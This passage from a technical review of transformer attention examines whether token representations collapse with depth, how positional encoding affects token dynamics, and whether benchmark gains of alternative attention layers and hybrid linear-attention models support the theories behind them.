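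Effective rank measures how many directions the token vectors spread across. It is the exponential of the entropy of the token matrix's singular values, after they are rescaled to sum to 1. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 10 and 1 give 1.36.

### Similarity by layer in trained models

*Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of all token pairs in 100 Wikipedia passages after every layer. In the smallest GPT-2 model, almost all similarities were near 1 in the deep layers. Qwen3-0.6B showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In larger models such as GPT2-xl and Qwen3-32B, the similarities stayed moderate or rose and then gradually fell.

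The summary statistic for each model is the rank correlation between layer number and average similarity, which captures the trend in similarity but not its level. A model whose similarity rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.12 scores 1, while one whose similarity fluctuates around 0.95 scores about 0.

Liu and colleagues trained four small models that differed only in the width of their feed-forward blocks. Wider blocks led to less similarity with depth, which fits the idea that these blocks counteract attention.

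They also followed Olmo-3 7B, a language model with public checkpoints, through training. The increase in similarity that the differential equation predicts was strongest at random initialization, weakened during training and eventually reversed.

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner had already found mixed results in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (2024). Tokens became more similar with depth in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet (ViT-B, ViT-L, DeiT-B and DeiT3-L). They became less similar in a small classifier trained on CIFAR, and similarity went up and down in a version of BERT.

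Dovonon and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that applies the same attention matrix and weights in every layer. For the two tokens at a right angle, the attention matrix has eigenvalue 1 for their average and 0.46 for their difference. If the value matrix multiplies vectors by λ, a residual layer multiplies the average by 1 + λ and the difference by 1 + 0.46λ. With λ = 0.5 these factors are 1.5 and 1.23, so the tokens become more alike. With λ = −0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.77, so the tokens become less alike.

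### Similarity between unrelated sentences

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) covers 21 language models, tested on 1,012 sentences in ten languages. It reports the average cosine similarity of 5,000 random pairs of hidden states and the number of principal components that explain 98% of the variance. The table gives the results for six models, each at the layer where its representations of different languages overlap most.

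| Model | Average cosine similarity | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average similarity between tokens, but the variance in OPT-6.7B is spread over thousands of directions. Similarity alone therefore does not show that the tokens have lost their variety.

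Directions outside the few dominant ones also carry information. In models where two components explained 98% of the variance, a simple classifier identified a token's language with 96% to 99% accuracy from the remaining directions, but could not identify it from those two components.

With so many sentences, most random pairs of tokens probably come from different sentences and never attend to each other. Their similarity must therefore come from something all sentences share, such as the weights, rather than from mutual attraction. Some versions of the differential equation allow this, because the value matrix can pull every sequence toward the same direction. But with an identity value matrix, each sequence would gather at its own point.

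### Groups of tokens

There is less direct evidence about groups. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) measures the share of a token's nearest neighbors that are the same word. In text with a varied vocabulary, this share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the final layers, still hundreds of times higher than chance.

Tokens form local groups, but these groups loosen in later layers. They may also have little to do with attraction between tokens, because copies of the same word start from the same vector, apart from position.

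*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) finds that effective rank falls to a minimum and then rises again in late layers. Merging alone would not produce this rise. The rise may occur because the output layer has to predict a different next word at each position.

*Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) counts groups of tokens in a six-block version of BERT and lists 11,601 tokens on their own and 2,260 pairs. These groups contain related vocabulary items, such as "electricity" and "electrical", not positions within one text, so they do not test the prediction.

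### Changes after further training

Fine-tuning usually changes the geometry only slightly. When Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned their 21 models on five tasks, their measures of overlap between languages shifted by a median of less than 0.025. Instruction tuning had a large effect on the smallest BLOOM model, reducing the number of components at the layer of greatest overlap from 20 to 2, but a modest effect on larger models.

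*MOOSComp* (2025) examines XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual model that reads the whole text at once, before and after it was trained to choose which tokens to delete from a prompt. Training made the kept and deleted tokens less similar in the later layers, but their similarity in the last layer remained high.

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on another 200 million tokens, but this barely reduced the similarity between token representations. Adding a penalty on small angles between the representations spread them out. However, *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) argues that collapse can help when the resulting arrangement suits the task.

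### Positional encoding and token dynamics

Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, ask how position information affects the motion of tokens. Their model has no normalization or feed-forward blocks, so tokens can change length, and it uses the same weights at every layer. With M = W W_V⁻¹, the differential equation becomes

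M dx_i/dt = ∇f(x_i), where f(u) = log Σ_j exp(uᵀWx_j).

They prove three results:

- If M is symmetric, (x_i − x_j)ᵀM(x_i − x_j) never decreases. This follows because f is convex. By this measure, tokens never get closer if M is positive definite and never get farther apart if M is negative definite.
- If M is negative definite and W is positive definite, all tokens shrink to zero. Pham and colleagues call this convergence.
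- If W_V has only positive eigenvalues and some eigenvector of its transpose has a positive dot product with every starting token, the tokens grow without limit. They call this divergence.

These names refer to length, so tokens that diverge can still cluster by direction. With identity matrices, the two tokens that start at a right angle move apart without limit, but the angle between them falls to about 74 degrees and stays there. Pham and colleagues also observe that diverging tokens form a few groups whose members move in similar directions.

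If W_V is minus the identity, the two tokens shrink to zero while the angle between them grows. So the tokens converge in the case where normalized tokens would repel each other.

Absolute positional encoding has little effect on the dynamics. Pham and colleagues add the position vector to each token at every layer, and if the sum is treated as the token, the equation is the same as without positional encoding. The 2017 transformer adds the vector once, which changes only the tokens' starting points.

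Rotary encoding makes the attention score depend on the distance between two positions. Pham and colleagues argue that this discourages convergence and give an example in which rotary encoding makes shrinking tokens grow. In a trained model without normalization and feed-forward blocks, token lengths and the distances between tokens grew faster with rotary encoding than with fixed position vectors.

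These results do not prove that rotary encoding prevents convergence in general, and the effect concerns the length of the token vectors. On the sphere with an identity value matrix, tokens that start in the same half still gather at one point, because rotary encoding keeps the attention weights positive.

### Tests on trained models

Pham and colleagues trained models whose weights had to satisfy their conditions, keeping the symmetric part of W positive definite and controlling the signs of the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of M. The results are averages over five runs, and lower values are better for the two text tasks.

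| Constraint | EnWik8 text, bits per character | WikiText-103, perplexity | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.331 | 32.37 | 71.80% |
| Convergence (all negative) | 1.350 | 33.05 | 71.34% |
| Half negative, half positive | 1.345 | 32.78 | 71.60% |
| Divergence (all positive) | 1.324 | 32.07 | 71.96% |

The order is the same on all three tasks, but the gain over the unconstrained model is small. These models also include normalization and feed-forward blocks, so the proofs do not cover them.

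In pretrained GPT-2 XL, DistilGPT2 and Llama 2 13B, about half the eigenvalues of each symmetric part were positive. The theorems about convergence and about growing or shrinking distances do not cover this mixed case. GPT-2 XL with random weights had the same proportions, so the check does not show what training does.

When Pham and colleagues removed normalization and feed-forward blocks from GPT-2, lengths and distances grew exponentially with depth. In the complete model, they rose in the early layers and then leveled off or fell. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from their predictions.

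### Whether the simplified model is relevant

The main objection to the model is that real transformers differ from it in almost every respect. They have a limited number of layers, and in 24 layers the two tokens at β = 10 turned by only an eighth of a degree. Their value matrices differ between layers and heads, so tokens can attract each other in one head and repel in another. Feed-forward blocks can also push tokens apart, as the experiment with wider blocks suggests.

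Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, constructs three tokens under a causal mask that settle in three directions at least 90 degrees apart, even after small changes to their starting points. This disproves the conjecture of Karagodin and colleagues that tokens under a causal mask end in at most two clusters. Several groups of tokens in the last layer of a trained model could therefore be permanent, rather than groups that have yet to merge.

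Pham and colleagues reply that simplification makes the analysis possible and can still capture the core behavior. The differential equation isolates how attention pulls tokens together, an effect that other parts of the network may counteract without removing. Work on random networks supports this reply, because a theory of how attention makes tokens alike correctly predicted which deep models would fail to train. The evidence from trained models is weaker, since token similarity often falls with depth or also appears between sentences that never interact.

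Three measurements could distinguish a real pull that other parts oppose from one that is absent in trained models:

- Measure the angles between tokens before and after each attention step, and again after each feed-forward block. A real pull would usually reduce the angles in the attention step, even if the next block increased them again.
- Subtract the average token vector over many texts, then compare pairs from the same text with pairs from different texts. Attraction through attention should affect only pairs from the same text.
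- Track individual groups from layer to layer, in the trained model and in a copy with random weights. Groups that merge but rarely split would support the account, while frequent splitting would count against it.

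## Whether better benchmark scores support an account

Several attention layers designed from these accounts beat softmax on benchmarks. When Teo and Nguyen's Scaled Attention beat softmax on ImageNet, they took this as a further sign that ordinary self-attention learns to approximate kernel principal component analysis. Nguyen and colleagues claim only that their scores show the regression framework is useful for designing layers. That claim is easier to support, because a framework can lead to a good layer even if it is wrong about what trained softmax layers do.

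### The gains over softmax

The table compares six designs against softmax attention. *Improving Transformers with Probabilistic Attention Keys* and Huang and Raza start from the mixture account, and Teo and Nguyen's RPC-Attention starts from kernel principal component analysis. Chen and colleagues start from singular value decomposition, and Santos and colleagues from kernel smoothing.

Long Range Arena tests models on long inputs, such as nested lists of arithmetic operations (ListOps) and reviews read byte by byte. The time-series tests cover ten datasets, including ones of heartbeats and spoken digits. RegBench tests how well a model continues strings from artificial languages. A positive gain means the new design did better, and a dash marks results without a spread.

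| Design | Benchmark | New design | Softmax | Gain | Spread and runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MGK, 4 heads | Long Range Arena, 3 tasks | 61.85% | 61.49% (8 heads) | 0.36 | –, 5 runs |
| Transformer-MGK, 4 heads | WikiText-103, perplexity | 28.86 | 29.60 (8 heads) | 0.74 | – |
| Transformer-MGK, 8 heads | WMT'14 translation, BLEU | 29.07 | 29.38 (16 heads) | −0.31 | – |
| Attention-BN+SH | Time series, 10 datasets | 73.22% | 72.07% | 1.15 | ±0.33 and ±0.47, 5 runs |
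| Attention-BN+SH | Long Range Arena, 5 tasks | 59.35% | 58.66% | 0.69 | ±0.29 and ±0.26, 5 runs |
| Attention-BN+SH | ImageNet | 72.25% | 72.23% | 0.02 | ±0.22 and ±0.23, 5 runs |
| RPC-Attention | ImageNet | 71.49% | 70.44% (tied) | 1.05 | –, 5 runs |
| RPC-Attention | WikiText-103, perplexity | 35.26 | 36.36 (tied) | 1.10 | –, 5 runs |
| Primal-Attention, last layer | Time series, 10 datasets | 73.1% | 71.9% | 1.2 | – |
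| Primal-Attention, last layer | Long Range Arena, 5 tasks | 60.4% | 58.8% | 1.6 | – |
| Primal-Attention, last layer | ImageNet | 79.8% | 79.8% | 0.0 | – |
| Primal-Attention, last layer | WikiText-103, perplexity | 31.0 | 33.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Primal-Attention, last layer | Simulated robot control, reward | 77.5 | 72.2 | 5.3 | ±6.0 and ±2.6, 3 runs |
| Gaussian Mixture Attention | Long Range Arena, 2 tasks | 53.07% | 52.68% | 0.39 | ±0.12 and ±0.48, 3 runs |
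| Gaussian Mixture Attention | WikiText-103, perplexity | 41.72 | 35.40 | −6.32 | ±0.21 and ±0.06, 3 runs |
| 1.5-entmax in Memory Mosaics | RegBench, 2,500 training examples | 94.3% | 93.7% | 0.6 | – |
| 1.5-entmax in Memory Mosaics | RegBench, 40,000 training examples | 95.5% | 95.4% | 0.1 | – |

The gains of Attention-BN+SH on time series and Long Range Arena are probably not due to random variation between runs, since they are about four times their standard error if the spreads are standard deviations. The gain of Gaussian Mixture Attention on Long Range Arena is only 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

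The softmax baselines differ more between papers than the gains do. On ListOps, softmax scored 36.76% in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments and 41.33% in Huang and Raza's, which used a larger model. Comparisons between designs are therefore useful only within one paper.

### Where the designs depart from their derivations

Attention-BN comes from adding batch normalization to the regression, which subtracts the mean key μ from queries and keys and divides by the standard deviation. Nguyen and colleagues found that subtracting the mean was enough, and they multiplied it by a tuned constant c. The score is then (q − cμ)·(k_j − cμ)/√D. Expanding the product gives four terms, and two of them are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. What remains is

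(q·k_j − cμ·k_j)/√D.

The new term lowers the weight of keys that resemble the average key, and each key's factor is the same for every query. In the mixture account, this changes the prior. In the three-token example with c = 1, it lowers the prior of key 3 from 0.69 to 0.36 and changes the output for token 1 from −0.42 to 0. In the kernel smoother account, the term is another factor on each key. The gain in benchmark scores therefore does not favor the regression account over the others.

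Attention-SH gives some heads fewer keys and values. In the derivation, this corresponds to fitting a regression to less data. But the layer averages neighboring tokens before computing the keys, so the keys are new points rather than a subset of the old ones. Even so, the two changes together cut computation on a document-matching task by almost 25% and memory during testing by 47%, while accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

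Transformer-MGK gives each position two keys and adds up their probabilities. It does not fit the mixture by EM, and versions closer to EM did no better. With one head and a separate matrix for each key, learning the priors by gradient descent gave 61.05% on Long Range Arena, while setting them to the average responsibilities gave 59.94%. Letting training adjust the variances lowered translation BLEU from 34.34 to 32.86.

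A more direct result is that two Gaussians per position fit the queries of a trained model better than one, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.182 against 0.292 in the second layer (lower is better). This supports the two-key design but does not show that the queries of a softmax model come from a mixture.

RPC-Attention starts from principal component pursuit, a method that separates a low-rank table from a few large errors. It splits the table of keys K into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S by minimizing

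(sum of the singular values of L) + λ(sum of the absolute entries of S), subject to L + S = K.

The usual algorithm updates L by subtracting a threshold from every singular value and setting negative results to zero. With a threshold of 1, singular values of 3 and 0.5 become 2 and 0. Teo and Nguyen replace this step with softmax attention, arguing that attention outputs tend to have low rank. Softmax has no such threshold, so the layer does not solve the stated problem. Their method also uses the keys themselves, while kernel principal component analysis uses the keys' feature vectors.

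The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. RPC-Attention beats a model with tied query and key matrices, but its 71.49% accuracy on ImageNet is below the 72.11% of the ordinary untied model. Adding the method to the untied model raises its accuracy by only 0.23 points.

The derivation predicts that RPC-Attention will help most when a corruption changes only some of the pixels, because principal component pursuit tolerates large errors in a few entries. RPC-Attention's gain over the tied model was 1.8 points for impulse noise, which changes only some pixels, and 1.5 points for Gaussian noise, which changes nearly every pixel. The largest gain was 3.7 points for fog, which covers the whole image. These results do not support the prediction, but the test is imperfect because a few changed pixels can alter many entries of the keys.

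Primal-Attention replaces softmax with cosine features and adds a second set of outputs. Without that set, a model with Primal-Attention in every layer averaged 45.6% on Long Range Arena, against 58.8% for softmax. Adding the second set raised the average to 57.5%, so much of the performance comes from a part that softmax attention lacks. Only the version that keeps softmax in the earlier layers beat the softmax baseline.

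Gaussian Mixture Attention does not compare queries with keys directly. Huang and Raza present it as an alternative to softmax, not as an explanation of how softmax works.

The sparse kernels follow their derivation most closely. Santos and colleagues tested them in Memory Mosaics, an architecture in which the queries are also the keys and each memory computes a Nadaraya–Watson average. The architecture mattered far more than the kernel. With 1,000 training examples on RegBench, a standard transformer reached 54.5% and Memory Mosaics with a Gaussian kernel reached 93.9%. Switching the kernel to 1.5-entmax changed the score by between −0.4 and 0.6 points across six training set sizes.

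### A more specific test of sparse kernels

Santos and colleagues also tested a prediction about sequence length. Under softmax, every irrelevant token gets some weight, so the total weight on irrelevant tokens grows with the sequence. If the relevant key scores 7 above every other key, it gets 94% of the weight when there are 64 other keys but only 35% when there are 2,048. A kernel with a cutoff can keep all the weight on the relevant key at both lengths.

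Models trained on sequences of length 64 were tested on recalling stored items from sequences up to 64 times as long. At 32 times the training length, accuracy was 61% with the 4/3-entmax kernel and 27% with a Gaussian kernel restricted to the 32 nearest keys.

This is better evidence than an average score because the kernel account gives a reason to expect the effect in this task. But the explanation is incomplete, since the restricted Gaussian also has a cutoff. Results also varied widely between runs. At 64 times the training length, normalized ReLU averaged 31%, but its best run reached 94%.

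### Similar gains from different theories

Attention-BN+SH, which is based on the regression account, and Primal-Attention, which is based on the singular value account, gained 1.15 and 1.2 points on the same ten time-series datasets. The regression account allows any value vectors, while the singular value account requires singular vectors. If a gain of this size confirmed the theory behind a design, it would confirm both accounts about equally. Flowformer, a linear-complexity design based on the conservation of flow in networks, reached 73.0% in Chen and colleagues' comparison, 1.1 points above softmax.

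Mamba is a more extreme case because it has no attention weights and instead updates a compressed running state. In Huang and Raza's tests on two Long Range Arena tasks, it averaged 62.20%, against 52.68% for softmax. Mamba's higher score is not evidence that softmax attention works by updating a running state.

A benchmark gain is evidence for an account only if the gain would be less likely if the account were wrong. Suppose a reader gives an account an even chance of being right, and expects a design based on it to beat its baseline 90% of the time if the account is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. Seeing a gain should then raise the reader's confidence from 50% to only 53%. The chance of a gain when the account is wrong is probably high, because researchers tune new designs and seldom publish those that don't beat the baseline.

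A method can improve benchmark scores even when the claim behind it fails, as RPC-Attention does. Sarıtaş and Yıldız found that trained value vectors do not match the ones that kernel principal component analysis requires, but this finding does not change RPC-Attention's scores.

### Rival explanations and controls

Extra parameters explain few of the gains in benchmark scores. Transformer-MGK with half the heads has fewer parameters than its baseline, and RPC-Attention has the same number as its baseline. Gaussian Mixture Attention has about 7% more parameters than softmax attention on Long Range Arena, but its gain there is small.

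Tuning is a more serious concern. For the time-series tests, Chen and colleagues searched nine combinations of two settings. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, softmax accuracy on these datasets varied between runs by an average of 0.64 points. If nine equally good settings varied as much, picking the best one for each dataset by its test score would raise the average by about 0.9 points without any real improvement. Choosing settings on separate validation data would avoid this problem. For Attention-BN, at least, tuning seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a version that learned the constant c in training did about as well on document matching.

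Small models may also exaggerate the gains. RPC-Attention's gain on ImageNet shrank from 1.05 points in a model with 5.2 million parameters to 0.10 points in ViT-base, although the larger model used fewer passes per layer. In Memory Mosaics, most sparse kernels had a lower validation loss than the Gaussian kernel in models with one or eight layers, but the losses were roughly equal in models with twelve. Santos and colleagues caution that all their models have fewer than a billion parameters.

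These control experiments would help identify the source of each gain:

| Design | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-BN | Any adjustment to the weight of individual keys helps | Add a learned bias for each key to softmax attention, without subtracting the mean |
| Transformer-MGK | A second key helps, however the layer combines the two | Keep both keys but combine their scores with a rule that has no probabilistic meaning |
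| RPC-Attention | Six passes through attention in the first layer help | Repeat ordinary attention six times, without the sparse part |
| Primal-Attention | The second set of outputs helps | Add that set to softmax attention, and separately train Primal-Attention without its penalty |
| Gaussian Mixture Attention | The extra parameters help | Enlarge the softmax model to the same size |

Every comparison should also give the baseline the same number of tuning attempts and report several runs. Even then, the controls would show only what makes the new layer better. To learn whether a softmax layer already behaves as an account describes, researchers need to measure softmax models.

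### Linear attention in practice

Linear attention is the strongest practical case for any of the accounts, because its reduction in computation follows directly from the kernel form. The linear transformer (2020) and Performer (2021) are early versions. Huang and Raza compared both with an optimized implementation of softmax attention.

| Measure | Softmax | Linear transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
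| ListOps accuracy | 41.33% | 40.03% | 40.65% |
| Review classification accuracy | 64.03% | 64.88% | 63.38% |
| WikiText-103 perplexity | 35.40 | 44.81 | 47.49 |
| Training speed on WikiText-103, tokens per second | 110,778 | 41,693 | 14,559 |
| Speed of one layer at 4,000 tokens, million tokens per second | 2.38 | 3.96 | 1.39 |
| Memory of one layer at 4,000 tokens, GB | 0.50 | 0.73 | 2.30 |

Linear attention was competitive at classification but much worse at predicting the next word. The linear transformer's layer was slower than softmax at 1,000 tokens and faster at 4,000. Its memory advantage was smaller against optimized softmax code, which needed 0.5 GB at 4,000 tokens, compared with 23 GB for softmax code that stores the whole attention matrix.

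Large models that use linear attention usually combine it with softmax layers. MiniMax-Text-01 (January 2025), which has 456 billion parameters, uses linear attention in seven of every eight layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025) and Moonshot's Kimi Linear (October 2025) use three linear layers for each softmax layer. Alibaba kept linear layers in Qwen3.5 (February 2026).

Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear needs up to 75% less memory to store keys and values, and generates text up to six times as fast at a context of a million tokens. Moonshot also reported that its quality was better than that of a softmax model of the same size trained in the same way. Alibaba reported that Qwen3-Next cost less than a tenth as much to train as an earlier model with 32 billion parameters. That saving can't be attributed to linear attention alone, because Qwen3-Next also activates only a small part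 of its network for each token.

The linear layers in Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear differ from a kernel smoother in an important way. They use the delta rule, which corrects the stored value for a key instead of averaging a new value into it. If M is the memory, k a key, v its value and η a step size, the update is

M ← M + η(v − Mk)kᵀ,

which is one gradient step on the squared error ½|v − Mk|². Suppose the key (1,0) appears first with the value 1 and then with the value 3. A smoother returns 2 for this key, while the delta rule with η = 1 returns 3. The kernel account explains why these layers are cheap, but the way they store information is closer to fitting a regression one example at a time.

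MiniMax returned to softmax in every layer with MiniMax-M2 in October 2025. The company explained that its earlier hybrid models had matched softmax on the standard benchmarks of the time, but that weaknesses in multi-step reasoning became clear at a larger scale.
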